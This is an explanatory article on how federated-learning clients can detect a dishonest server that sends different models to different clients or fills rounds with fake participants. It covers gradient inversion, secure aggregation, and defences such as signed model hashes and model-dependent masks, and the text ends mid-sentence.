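# How clients in federated learning can check that they all received the same model and who is taking part

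## How federated learning works and how its server can deceive clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by separate participants, such as phones, hospitals or banks, without the raw data leaving them. A central server sends the current model to these participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own private data and sends back the resulting changes, called its update. The server then combines the updates to produce the next version of the model.

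In federated learning, the server picks the participants, sends each one a model, and usually carries every message between them. A dishonest server can send different models to different clients, or fill a round with fake clients, and so work out one person's contribution from a sum designed to hide it. Clients can check for this in several ways, and researchers disagree about which matters most.

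### One training round

A phone's keyboard guesses the next word as its owner types. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, by Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues at Google (2016), discusses how to train such a predictor on people's text messages without collecting the messages. Its example has perhaps ten million phones, with about ten thousand taking part in any one round. The clients taking part in a round are its cohort.

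The server picks the cohort and sends every member the current parameters $\theta_t$, the long list of numbers that makes up the model. Each client draws a batch of its own examples, measures the model's error on them, and computes the gradient, which records for every parameter how the error would change if that parameter moved slightly. The client returns the gradient. The server averages what it receives and takes a step:

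$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{c \in K} g_c$$

where $K$ is the cohort, $g_c$ is the gradient from client $c$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Then the next round starts, with a new cohort.

This version is called FedSGD. In FedAvg, which *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) describes as the most widely used rule, a client takes several such steps on its own and returns its changed parameters for the server to average. Here, "update" means what a client sends back in either version.

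Federations also differ in who the clients are. Some consist of a few organisations that take part throughout training. Others consist of phones, any of which may take part in only one round. A phone that does so has no models from earlier rounds to compare a suspicious one with.

### What a single update gives away

The client doesn't send any text messages in that exchange, but it computes its gradient from them, so the gradient contains information about them. Common designs of the keyboard model have at least one parameter per vocabulary word whose gradient is non-zero only if that word occurs in the client's data. Anyone who reads the update can therefore list the recently typed words by looking for the non-zero entries, as Bonawitz and colleagues pointed out.

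Images take a little algebra. Suppose each neuron in the network's first layer computes $z = w \cdot x + b$ from the whole input $x$, then passes $z$ on if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. (This rule is the ReLU function, which matters again below.) Write $c$ for the rate at which the error changes with $z$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = c\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = c .$$

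The server sees both quantities. It divides one by the other and gets $x$, the private image, exactly.

The division recovers an example only if no other example in the batch activated the neuron. Otherwise, the examples' contributions add up and the division returns a useless blend. This limited earlier single-round attacks to recovering about half of a batch of 100. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes a way past this limit. Once the server has recovered one example, it can compute that example's share of the gradient, subtract it, and look for neurons where only one unknown example is left. Repeating this recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, with their labels, from one update and without changing the model. However, the tests used a small network with two layers and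 random starting weights, and the method needs a first layer of the kind just described.

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed private text from single updates of current transformer language models, including the four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. For models that generate text, the score for word overlap between the reconstructed and original text stayed above 70% even with modest protective noise added to the gradient.

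In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that start from a guessed image, compute the update it would have produced, and adjust the guess until that update matches the real one. They judged reconstruction improbable for modern image classifiers and object detectors in realistic configurations, even when the update came from a single image. They left out exact algebraic attacks such as the division above, attackers with a learned model of what the data looks like, and servers that tamper with the model. Their result is therefore compatible with the peeling attack, and it offers little reassurance to a client that doesn't know which attack it faces. This uncertainty has had practical consequences. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict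 readmission after heart failure. The pilot went no further after the national privacy authority concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose.

All of these attacks work for a passive server, which follows the rules and only studies the updates it receives. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an active server, which manipulates the model before sending it out. A crafted model is one whose parameters the server has chosen so that clients' updates reveal their training data. Active attacks can reconstruct more of that data than passive ones, but clients may be able to detect the manipulation.

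### Adding up updates without seeing them

The server needs only the sum of the clients' updates to compute their average. Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that give the server this sum and nothing else. The best-known design hides each update by adding random numbers that cancel when the updates are summed.

Suppose three clients have updates 5, 8 and 4, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so numbers wrap round at 100 as hours do at 12. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a pairwise mask, that the server doesn't know. Clients 1 and 2 share 17, clients 1 and 3 share 40, and clients 2 and 3 share 29. Within each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own.

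| Client | Update | Masks | Value sent to the server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | +17 +40 | 62 |
| 2 | 8 | −17 +29 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | −40 −29 | 35 |

The server adds 62, 20 and 35 to get 117, which wraps around to 17, the true total of 5, 8 and 4. The masks cancel because each one is added once and subtracted once. The server can't learn anything about client 3's update from the 35 alone, because any possible update could have produced 35 with some choice of masks.

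Real updates have millions of entries, so sending a mask of that length to every other client would be impractical. In the full protocol, from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017), each client publishes a public key and keeps a matching secret key. Any two clients can each combine their own secret key with the other's public key to get the same short number, which nobody else can compute. Each then uses this number as the seed for a pseudorandom generator, a function that expands it into a full-length mask that looks random. With about a thousand clients and a million entries per update, a client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would by sending its update unmasked.

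The design must also handle phones that lose their connection. If client 3 drops out after the others have applied their masks, its half of each pair is missing and the sum is meaningless. The remaining clients therefore need a way to help the server reconstruct client 3's masks. But if client 3 was only slow, its masked value of 35 may arrive after the others have revealed 40 and 29. The server can then compute 35 + 40 + 29 = 104, which wraps round to client 3's private value, 4. A malicious server could cause this deliberately by claiming that client 3 had dropped out.

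The remedy is a second mask that each client picks for itself, the self-mask. Say client 3 picks 50 and sends 85 instead of 35. Stripping off the pairwise masks now leaves 54, which is as uninformative as before. For each client the server may ask the others for help with the pairwise masks (if that client dropped out) or with the self-mask (if it stayed), and an honest client never answers both requests about the same person. In full, client $u$ with update $x_u$ sends

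$$y_u = x_u + \mathrm{PRG}(b_u) + \sum_{v > u} \mathrm{PRG}(s_{u,v}) - \sum_{v < u} \mathrm{PRG}(s_{u,v}) \pmod R$$

where $s_{u,v}$ is the seed that $u$ and $v$ share, $b_u$ is the seed of the self-mask, PRG is the pseudorandom generator, and $R$ is the number at which the arithmetic wraps round.

This help comes from secret sharing. At the start, each client splits its secret key and its self-mask seed into $n$ pieces, one for each member of the cohort, such that any $t$ pieces restore the secret and fewer than $t$ reveal nothing about it. The round can finish as long as $t$ clients remain connected to the end. To protect against a server acting alone, $t$ must exceed half the cohort, or two thirds if up to a third of the clients may be colluding with the server.

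### Different models for different clients

Bonawitz and colleagues proved that a server in this protocol learns only sums over a large part of the cohort, even if it deviates from the rules. Their proof treats the clients' updates as inputs outside the server's control. In federated learning, the server can influence the updates because each client computes its update from parameters that the server supplied. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) developed an attack that uses this influence in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*. Model inconsistency is their term for a server sending different parameters to different clients in the same round.

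Suppose the server in the three-client example wants client 3's update. It sends client 3 the honest model, and sends clients 1 and 2 a model crafted so that every gradient is zero, whatever the data. Clients 1 and 2 follow the protocol and mask their zeros, sending 57 and 12. Client 3 sends 35 as before. The total is 104, which wraps round to 4. Because the masks cancel and the other two updates are zero, this sum is client 3's update alone. The server can then reconstruct the data behind it.

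A larger cohort doesn't help, because even 9,999 updates of zero add up to zero. Better cryptography doesn't help either. Pasquini and colleagues replaced the aggregation protocol in their analysis with an imaginary trusted party that adds correctly and reveals only the total, and the attack still works without any colluding clients.

The server can easily produce these zero gradients in a network that uses ReLU, which has zero output and zero slope for every input at or below zero. If the server sets a layer's weights to zero and its biases to zero or less, the layer's ReLUs receive only such inputs, whatever the client's data, and no gradient passes back through the layer. In a plain network, the server needs to do this only to the first layer, provided that no other bias is positive. The last layer's bias usually still receives a gradient, but it is a tiny part of the model and the server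 can ignore it. Pasquini and colleagues also give a method for networks without ReLU, which modifies the last two layers. Under FedAvg, the silenced clients return the crafted parameters unchanged, so the server subtracts one copy of those parameters per silenced client from the total and keeps the remainder.

This attack, called gradient suppression, is crude because clients 1 and 2 could notice that their gradients are zero everywhere and refuse to continue. If every client with zero gradients did that, too few would remain for the server to unmask anything. Client 3 can't notice anything wrong, since its model is the real one, so it depends on clients whose own data isn't being targeted to detect the attack. The server can also make the attack harder to notice by giving the other clients a well-trained model, whose gradients are naturally small, and the target an untrained one, whose gradient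 then dominates the sum.

Their second attack, which is harder to detect, lets the server learn the answer to one yes-or-no question about the target's data, such as whether a particular photograph is in the batch. The signal (the "canary") can sit in as few as two parameters. In the experiment these were the scale and shift of one channel near the end of ResNet20, a standard image network. The server trains the target's copy of the model so that these two parameters receive a gradient only if the chosen photograph is present. In everyone else's copy it sets both to zero, so that they receive no gradient and the rest of the model works normally. After aggregation, the sum at those two positions comes from the target alone, and a non-zero value means the photograph is present. Pasquini and colleagues tried this on three image datasets, with 50 target images for each setting, and the answer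 was right about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128. All the errors were false alarms, often caused by similar-looking images. To train the target's copy this way, the server needs a separate dataset of the same general kind as the clients' data, though the two need not be closely alike. Honest gradients already contain many zeros, especially late in training, so two more are hard for a client to spot.

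Protocol designers still plan for this. *NOMAI*, a protocol from October 2026, splits the work of a round among committees. It makes them confirm before any computation that they all received the same weights, to prevent the recovery of one participant's gradient.

### What a client sees, and what it would like to know

Apart from its own data, all the information a client has about a round comes through the server. Phones generally can't connect to one another directly, and they have no built-in way to recognise one another. Client 3 in the example has the model it received, its own update, and some public keys that supposedly belong to clients 1 and 2, but not their models or updates. Client 3 could ask which model client 1 received, but the question would go to the server, which could write the answer itself.

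Three standard tools narrow this gap. A model hash is a short fingerprint of the parameters that is easy to send and in practice differs whenever any parameter differs. The canary's two altered parameters barely show in an update, but they would change the hash completely. A digital signature on the hash lets client 3 verify that the message came from whoever holds client 1's secret key. The server can still withhold the message, but it can't rewrite it. To verify the signature, client 3 needs client 1's real public key, and if the server distributes the keys, it can substitute its own. The scheme therefore also needs a key directory, more often called a public key infrastructure (PKI), which tells clients which public key belongs to which participant and lets participants register keys only for themselves.

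In 2016, Bonawitz and colleagues did without a directory and let the server relay the keys. They acknowledged that the server could impersonate clients to one another, but thought this tolerable, partly because the code for that step is small enough for a public audit or for an outside party to run. When the server may be malicious, their 2017 protocol requires either a directory or a server that behaves honestly during the first exchange of keys. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) still relies on an honest registration phase and constrains the server only after that phase.

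Suppose clients 1 and 2 in the example are Sybil clients, participants that the server has made up. The server then knows the masks 40 and 29 because it chose the keys that generate them. It also holds enough shares to remove client 3's self-mask, so it can recover the 4 directly. This works even though every client received the same correct model and all the hashes match.

A client may therefore want to know whether its model is the same as everyone else's, whether the other clients are real and independent of the server, and whether the model itself is harmless. Confirming one does not establish the others, since a server could send the same maliciously crafted model to a cohort of real clients. Attack research tends to assume that clients make no such checks. *No More Guessing* (2026), for instance, assumes that clients trust the server and apply whatever parameters they receive without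 verifying them.

Researchers hold four views about which defence to prioritize. Pasquini and colleagues would have clients compare models, either by exchanging signed hashes or by deriving the masks from the received parameters, so that the masks cancel only if the parameters agree. Others would first check who is taking part, because a mask shared with a client the server invented hides nothing from the server. A third group wants the server to publish its keys and models in public logs, so that sending different versions to different clients leaves evidence. Carletti and colleagues would have each client examine the weights on its own device, without help from the server or other clients.

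## Comparing the received model with other clients

Gradient suppression and the canary are two uses of model inconsistency, and Pasquini and colleagues expect more. Every such attack requires the server to send its target a different model from the one it sends the other clients. If clients can confirm that they all received the same model, they stop all of these attacks, including ones nobody has devised yet, without having to recognise any particular one, which is the main reason to prevent model inconsistency at its source.

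Most alternatives limit the harm a server can do by sending clients different models, but don't prevent it from sending them. Clients that quit when their gradients are zero stop gradient suppression but not the canary attack. The other familiar defence is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to a result that one person's data makes little visible difference to it. In the deployments that Pasquini and colleagues describe, the server adds this noise after summing the updates, so a dishonest server can leave it out. Clients can add noise themselves, and enough of it blurs the target's update, but it also makes the model less accurate. The server still knows whose update it has, because everyone else contributed zeros. Colluding clients can also leave out their share of the noise.

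The server can also repeat the attack with little effort. Gradient suppression takes one round per target, so a server could target each client in a cohort of $n$ over $n$ attack rounds, with honest rounds in between to keep the training going. With canaries, it can test several clients in the same round. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues point out that the attack requires only slight changes on the server's side, and they recommend the same remedy of verifying that the clients all hold the same model.

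Perhaps the best argument for comparing models is that clients already using secure aggregation against a malicious server needn't trust anyone new. Both procedures require clients to know one another's real public keys, so a federation can use the same key directory for both. Who runs that directory is a separate problem. The comparison shows only that clients received the same model. If the server sends one crafted model to everybody, every check described below passes.

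### Signed hashes

In the three-client example, the server is trying to learn client 3's update, which is 4. It sends client 3 the honest model, with hash A7, and sends clients 1 and 2 a crafted model with hash C2.

Suppose the server gives clients 1 and 2 a model with hash C2 and client 3 a model with hash A7, and the clients just send their hashes to one another through the server. The server can tell client 3 that the others reported A7, and tell clients 1 and 2 that client 3 reported C2. Each client then sees three matching hashes. Sending the full parameters instead of a hash doesn't help, because the server can replace them with a copy of the model the recipient already holds.

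Pasquini and colleagues therefore add signatures:

1. Each client hashes the parameters it received and signs the hash with its secret key.
2. The server forwards every signed hash to every other member of the cohort.
3. Each client looks up the senders' public keys and verifies the signatures.
4. Each client compares the hashes with its own and aborts if any of them differs.

Client 3 now receives C2 with client 1's signature on it. The server can't replace C2 with A7 because it can't produce client 1's signature on A7. Client 3 therefore aborts, and the server never gets client 3's masked value.

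The clients must finish comparing models before any of them sends its masked update, because detecting a mismatch afterwards is too late. This adds a trip through the server, but the clients can often combine it with the key exchange. The signed message should also identify the round. Otherwise the server could save client 1's signature from an earlier round, send client 3 that round's model again, and forward the old signature as if it were new.

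Missing signatures are harder to handle because client 3 can't tell whether the server withheld a message or a phone lost its connection. If client 3 ignored missing signatures, the server could defeat the check by withholding every signature on C2. So a client whose signature doesn't arrive has to leave the round, along with its masks, and client 3 should continue only if enough others remain.

A mismatch does not by itself prove that the server sent different models. Client 1's signature on C2 shows only that client 1 reported C2, and a colluding or malfunctioning client could report a hash for a model that the server never sent. If the server also had to sign each model it sends, two different models with its signature for the same round would be evidence against the server.

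### Sending the codes by another route

Clients need signatures because the central server, which they are checking, relays their messages. In *RLSA-PFL*, Sultan, Bo and colleagues (2025) add several intermediate servers between the clients and the central server, and suggest that companies such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure could run them. Each client has a private channel to every intermediate server, so the central server can't alter the messages sent on that channel.

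The scheme uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that one computes from a message and a secret key. At the end of a round, the central server sends the new model $\theta$ to the clients. It also picks a random key $s$ and computes

$$R = H(\theta) + s, \qquad S = \mathrm{MAC}_s(\theta)$$

where $H$ is the hash function. It signs this pair and sends it to the intermediate servers, which pass it on. Each client subtracts the hash of its own model from $R$. If the client holds $\theta$, the subtraction gives $s$, and the tag it computes with $s$ equals $S$. A client with a different model gets the wrong key and a tag that doesn't match. The client also compares the tags that arrive from the different intermediate servers, and it stops taking part in the training if anything disagrees.

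One honest intermediate server is enough, because it forwards the same pair to every client and a pair should fit only one model. If dishonest servers deliver a different pair, the client sees two tags that don't match. At least two clients must also be honest. If only one is, the colluding clients could subtract their own updates from the sum to recover the honest client's update, regardless of which model it received.

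Which clients notice the attack depends on which model the central server used to compute the pair. If it used client 3's honest model, only clients 1 and 2 find a mismatch and withdraw. Client 3's check passes, so it does not learn of the attack. A separate rule protects client 3: an intermediate server refuses to add up updates from fewer than a threshold number of clients. However, colluding clients could make up that number. Exchanging signed hashes would let client 3 detect the attack itself, because it sees the other clients' hashes.

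A MAC is also a slightly odd choice for this check, because its usual guarantee holds against people who don't know the key, and here the central server being checked chooses the key. The check is sound only if the server can't find a key and tag that fit two different models. MACs built on a good hash function have this property, but not every MAC does.

In the steps Sultan and colleagues describe, the codes for the next round's model go to the clients that were active in the round just ended. This works for hospitals that stay for the whole training, but less well for phones, since a phone that joins for a single round isn't on the list of recipients. The first model is sent without this check.

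### When clients may not see the model

In *NOMAI*, the server hides its weights from the clients, for example because a company regards them as its property. It uses secret sharing to split the weights and gives shares to several committees of clients, which compute the gradients on the shares. The committees cannot check that they received the same weights by comparing hashes of their shares, because the shares are random and differ even when the weights are identical.

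The committees test for equality on the shares themselves, which works because people who hold shares of two numbers can compute shares of the difference without learning either number. For example, suppose a dishonest server has given three committees shares of 6, 9 and 3 for a single weight.

First, every committee adds fresh randomness to its shares and passes them to one main committee. The main committee then computes shares of each committee's difference from the first, here 3 and −3. Simply adding these would give zero and hide the tampering, so the main committee first multiplies each difference by a public random number. With 11 and 7, the result is 33 − 21 = 12. In general it computes

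$$\Delta = \sum_{i=2}^{c} r_i \left( w^{(i)} - w^{(1)} \right)$$

where $w^{(i)}$ is the weight that committee $i$ received, $r_i$ is the random number for that committee, and $c$ is the number of committees. If all the weights agree, $\Delta$ is zero whatever the random numbers are. If they don't, $\Delta$ could still be zero by bad luck, but the arithmetic runs modulo $2^{61}-1$, so this happens about once in two billion billion tries.

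Instead of opening the 12 itself, the members each raise a public number $g$ to the power of their share, and together these values give $g^{12}$. Since $g^0 = 1$, any result other than 1 means the weights differ, and the protocol aborts. A further test confirms that the shares within each committee belong together, so the server can't cheat by confusing the members of one committee.

The formal security definition of *NOMAI* requires the protocol to abort if the weights differ, and the security proof covers this requirement. The proof assumes that each committee has no more than a fixed number of corrupt members when public randomness selects the committees from a population in which a bounded fraction of users is corrupt. Hiding the weights also prevents clients from inspecting them for signs of tampering.

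### Masks that depend on the model

The second proposal from Pasquini and colleagues, which they call conditional secure aggregation, does not require clients to compare models. Each client uses the model it received to compute its pairwise masks, so the masks cancel only between clients with the same model.

To do this, clients $u$ and $v$ replace the pseudorandom generator with a function $F$ that takes both their shared secret $s_{u,v}$ and the model:

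$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v > u} F(s_{u,v}, \theta_u) - \sum_{v < u} F(s_{u,v}, \theta_u) \pmod R$$

where $\theta_u$ is the model that client $u$ received and the other symbols mean what they did before. (The formula omits the self-masks, which stay as they were.) For each pair, the total contains $F(s_{u,v}, \theta_u) - F(s_{u,v}, \theta_v)$. This is zero if the two models are the same and looks like a random number if they aren't.

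With the honest model, the three clients' secrets give the earlier masks of 17, 40 and 29. With the crafted model, the same secrets give 71, 52 and 8. The server again silences clients 1 and 2 and sends the honest model only to client 3.

| Client | Model | Update | Masks | Value sent to the server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | crafted | 0 | +71 +52 | 23 |
| 2 | crafted | 0 | −71 +8 | 37 |
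| 3 | honest | 4 | −40 −29 | 35 |

The total is 95. The 71 has cancelled, because clients 1 and 2 hold the same model, but client 3's masks have not:

$$4 + (52 - 40) + (8 - 29) = -5 \equiv 95 \pmod{100}$$

The server has both models but not the secrets, so it can't compute the 52, 40, 8 or 29, and any update from 0 to 99 could have led to 95. The canary fails in the same way. Although the server reads its answer from only two positions in the sum, the target's model still differs from everyone else's. $F$ produces an unrelated mask for any difference between models, so the mismatch scrambles every position, including those two.

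$F$ has to mix the secret and the model thoroughly. If clients just added a fingerprint of the model to their old masks, the server could compute the fingerprints of both models and subtract them. Pasquini and colleagues therefore ask for a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key, even someone who chooses the other input, as the server does here by supplying the models.

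Ma, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Flamingo*, adopted a variant for their own secure aggregation system. Their clients append the hash of the model to the seed and expand the result:

$$\mathrm{PRG}\big(h_{u,v,t} \,\|\, \mathrm{Hash}(\theta_u)\big)$$

where $h_{u,v,t}$ is the seed that clients $u$ and $v$ use in round $t$, and $\|$ means writing one string after the other. Strictly speaking, the standard guarantee for a pseudorandom generator covers only random seeds, and the server influences part of this one. Ma and colleagues assume a function that maps such longer seeds to the standard length without loss of security.

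The seed includes the round number so that the pairwise masks change every round, even if the model doesn't. If a pair of clients kept one secret for many rounds and derived the seed from only that secret and the model, the server could send the same model twice and get the same pairwise masks twice. It could then remove the self-masks from client 3's two submissions and subtract one from the other to learn how client 3's update had changed between the rounds.

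Both variants are attractive largely because they add no messages. The argument for them is convincing but informal. Pasquini and colleagues sketch the idea without a formal proof. The main security theorem of Ma and colleagues covers the summation, with the clients' updates as given inputs, as did the original proofs for secure aggregation.

### Colluding clients, dropouts and sparse networks of masks

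A pairwise mask protects client 3 only as long as the server doesn't know the secret used to compute it. Suppose client 2 colludes and gives the server the secret it shares with client 3. The server can now compute both versions of that mask, 8 and 29, and correct the total for the difference of 21. It gets 95 + 21 = 116, which wraps round to 16. The true update is 4, and the remaining 12 comes from client 1's mismatched mask. If client 1 colludes too, the server can subtract the 12 and recover the update. The new masks therefore protect client 3 if at least one partner with a different model is honest, but not otherwise.

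Dropouts have a similar effect. In the 2017 protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, the remaining clients help the server reconstruct the secret key of a client that has dropped out. The server can use this key to compute every secret that the client shared, and then the mask for any model. If the server claims that client 1 has dropped out, it learns the 71 and the 40 and removes them from the values that clients 2 and 3 sent, which leaves 8 and 75. Their sum is 83, and the mismatch between clients 2 and 3 still hides the 4. To uncover it, the server would have to declare client 2 gone as well, which would leave too few clients to finish the round.

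The threshold gives the same protection in larger cohorts. With 900 clients, that protocol tolerates up to 299 colluding ones and needs at least 601 to stay until the end, so at least 302 of those that stay are honest. If an honest client received the same model as the target, its update is part of the sum, and if it received a different one, its masks turn the sum into noise. This assumes that the honest clients agree on who has dropped out, which is why secure aggregation protocols for malicious servers make them cross-check the list.

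However, once the server reconstructs a key, it continues to know it. If clients kept their keys for later rounds, the server could compute the masks of any client that had ever dropped out, again for any model. Clients in the 2017 design therefore need new keys each round. Ma and colleagues avoid the need for new keys by having clients encrypt only the current round's seeds. A small group of clients, called decryptors, jointly decrypts dropouts' seeds, and the long-term secrets never leave the clients.

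In large cohorts, each client usually shares masks with only a few others, called its neighbours, to save work. The links between neighbours form a network. Suppose this network stays connected after the colluding clients and dropouts are removed. If the server then sends some of the remaining clients one model and the rest another, at least two neighbours will have different models, however the server assigns them. The masks those neighbours share don't cancel, so the total is noise.

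If the network splits into disconnected parts, the server can send each part a different model and the masks will still cancel. But it could also add up each part separately if the models were identical, so the privacy of the larger sum is already lost. Masks that depend on the model therefore need the same connected network that secure aggregation already needs.

According to Ma and colleagues, a 2020 protocol by Bell and colleagues lets a malicious server learn two separate sums from a cohort of 5,000 if a fifth of the clients drop out and a fifth collude. The new masks could then enforce a single model within the group of clients behind each sum, but not across both groups. In Ma and colleagues' own system, the decryptors refuse to help unless the remaining clients form a connected network and each has enough neighbours online to make it very unlikely that all of them are colluding. If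 one client in ten colludes, the chance that ten randomly chosen neighbours all do is about one in ten billion.

The server must not be able to choose the neighbours, so in that system a public random string determines them. The calculation also assumes that only a limited fraction of clients works for the server, but a server that can invent clients can exceed any such limit.

### Knowing about an attack and merely surviving it

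With signed hashes, client 3 finds out about the attack before it sends anything, because it has a message from client 1 with the wrong hash. The app can warn its owner, keep the message and refuse to join later rounds. With masks that depend on the model, client 3 sends its value and hears nothing more. Only the server sees the 95, so no client knows that the server tried anything. The server has wasted one round of training and can try again later with a different target.

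Silent failure is also a problem for honest servers. If one phone has a corrupted or outdated copy of the model, its masks no longer match those of the other phones, and the sum for the whole cohort becomes noise. The server can't tell which phone is responsible because every masked value looks random. If the phones had sent signed hashes first, the server would have identified the mismatched phone and could have restarted the round without it.

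If all hashes must match, one malicious client can stop training by signing a wrong hash in every round. The masks give such a client no new power, since any client in secure aggregation can already ruin the sum by sending garbage.

A federation could reasonably use both the masks and the hash comparison. The masks protect client 3 even if the comparison has a flaw or the server finds a way to withhold messages, and the hashes show why a round failed.

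### Training without a common round

Everything so far assumes that an honest server gives all the clients in a round the same model. In asynchronous training, even an honest server doesn't do this, because it doesn't wait for slow clients. Each client starts from whatever version is current when it connects, and the server combines updates as they come in. One sum may contain an update computed from version 12, another from version 13 and a third from version 14.

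Both mechanisms then fail even without an attack. The signed hashes differ every time, so clients that require a match never finish a round. The masks never cancel, so the server gets only noise. If clients relax the rule and accept different models, they can no longer tell a genuine version 13 from a crafted one. Pasquini and colleagues noted that asynchronous secure aggregation permits this mixing by design, and left an efficient solution as an open problem.

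Clients need an agreed list of genuine versions and a limit on how far apart the versions in one sum may be. With the list alone, the server could still send a very early genuine version to client 3 and the latest one to everyone else. Client 3's larger gradient would then dominate the sum.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Aion*, offer a partial answer. They replace the single summing server with several aggregators, 16 for example, which must agree on the model for each round and sign it jointly. A client trains only on a model that carries this joint signature. The scheme tolerates $f$ dishonest aggregators out of $n$ as long as $n \geq 3f + 1$, so 5 out of 16, and a valid signature takes $n - f$ of them, or 11. Any two groups of 11 out of 16 have at least 6 members in common, and at most 5 of those are dishonest. For two different models to get signatures in the same round, at least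 one honest aggregator would have to sign both, which it won't do. Client 3 can therefore check its model without hearing from clients 1 and 2 at all. (The signature should cover the round number too, or a dishonest aggregator could give client 3 an old model with a genuine signature.)

That leaves the late updates. In the pairwise design, the server has to discard them, because the other clients have already revealed the latecomer's pairwise masks and can't safely reveal its self-mask too. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, each client $i$ has a secret $m_i$ and adds just one mask, with the convenient property that masks add up when their secrets do:

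$$\mathrm{HPRF}(m_1, r) + \mathrm{HPRF}(m_2, r) = \mathrm{HPRF}(m_1 + m_2, r)$$

where HPRF is the function that produces the masks and $r$ is the round. (The version they use introduces small rounding errors, which a separate step removes.) The aggregators hold shares of every client's secret. They add the shares of the clients that arrived on time, reconstruct only the sum of those secrets, and use it to remove the combined mask.

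At that point, nobody has revealed anything about the latecomers' masks. When their updates arrive, the aggregators treat them as a separate group, remove the group's combined mask, scale the result down and add it to the next round's model. Updates from different model versions are therefore combined only after unmasking. Each masked sum contains updates from a single round, so the server can't exploit differences between versions within it.

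The group of latecomers must include at least two honest clients, because the sum of a single late update is that update. The method also still depends on rounds. It handles clients that finish late, but fully asynchronous training may have no group of clients that started from the same version. Clients must also trust that fewer than a third of the aggregators are dishonest, which the signed hashes and the model-dependent masks did not require.

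## Checking who takes part in the round

Comparing models protects client 3 only if some of the clients it compares with are honest. If clients 1 and 2 in the three-client example work for the server, all three hashes can match, but the server can still subtract their updates, 5 and 8, from the total of 17 to learn that client 3's update is 4.

Nguyen, Thai and colleagues (2022), in *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning*, call this a biased selection attack because it depends on the server's freedom to choose which clients take part. The attack works as well with Sybil clients as with real colluders.

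Nguyen and colleagues also describe a version without colluders. In one round, the server picks client 3 and a group of honest clients. In the next, it picks the same group without client 3 and sends out the same model again. The honest clients start from the same parameters and train on the same data, so their updates hardly change, and the difference between the two sums is roughly client 3's update. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with the data spread over 50 clients and six clients in each round. From the recovered approximation, they guessed whether a given photograph was in the target's training data. They were right 74% of the time on average and 92% of the time for one class of photographs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

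### Lying about who has dropped out

The server also tells the clients who is still connected, and it can lie about this even if it did not choose the cohort. An honest client helps to remove client 3's pairwise masks if told that client 3 has dropped out, or its self-mask if told that it has stayed, but never both. A dishonest server can tell some clients that client 3 has dropped out and the rest that it is still connected. Each client then gives the help that matches what it was told, and the server may collect enough to remove both kinds of mask.

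The 2017 protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues includes a consistency round to prevent this:

1. The server collects the masked updates and sends every client a list of the survivors, the clients that are still present.
2. Each client checks that the list contains at least $t$ clients, including itself, where $t$ is the number of shares that restore a secret. It then signs the list and returns the signature.
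3. The server forwards the signatures.
4. Each client checks that it has at least $t$ valid signatures on the same list that it signed. Only then does it release its shares, which cover the self-masks of the clients on the list and the secret keys of those missing from it.

In a cohort of 100 clients with $t = 67$, two different lists would need 134 signatures between them. Honest clients sign only once each, which gives 100 signatures, so at most one list can pass. Without the consistency round, the server could give every client a different list. Each list may leave out 33 clients, which makes 3,300 omissions in all, and the server can restore a client's secret key if 67 lists omit that client. It could therefore restore 49 keys and learn the sum of the other 51 updates, although the protocol promises that any sum covers at least 67 updates.

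Colluding clients upset this count because they can sign both lists. Suppose 34 of the 100 collude. The server tells 33 of the honest clients that client 3 has dropped out and the other 33 that it has stayed. Each list gets 33 honest signatures and 34 from colluders, which makes 67, so both groups carry on. Each group then supplies 33 shares, the colluders add their own 34, and the server restores both client 3's secret key and its self-mask. With only 33 colluders the attack fails, because each group would need 34 honest clients and only 67 are available. In general, a server needs at least

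$$x = 2t - n$$

colluders in a cohort of $n$. Raising $t$ to 80 increases this from 34 to 60, but the round then fails if more than 20 phones lose their connection.

Other protocols check the survivors differently. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), several intermediate servers compare the participant lists they received from the main server and treat any difference as an attack. *FedPoP* (İşler, van Kempen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier scheme in which the server must announce the online clients on a public blockchain. Everyone sees the same announcement, but anyone can also see which clients took part and how often. FedPoP's own system avoids this exposure by letting a client prove anonymously, after training, that it contributed to a model. It assumes that the server follows the rules during training, so it doesn't address false dropouts.

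Checking signatures doesn't keep colluders out of the cohort. *Setup Once, Secure Always* treats signatures as its protection against Sybil attacks. They stop a server from impersonating an existing client, but a Sybil client with its own registered key can produce valid signatures. Letting clients choose their partners within the cohort isn't enough either. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, each client draws its neighbours at random, which stops the server from surrounding one client with a few colluders. But if most of the cohort works for the server, most of the neighbours will too.

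### Colluders who leave out their noise

Colluders too few to break secure aggregation can still weaken differential privacy. In distributed differential privacy, each client adds a small share of noise to its update before masking it, so that the sum contains the planned amount. The strength of the protection depends on a number $\varepsilon$. For any outcome that the server might see,

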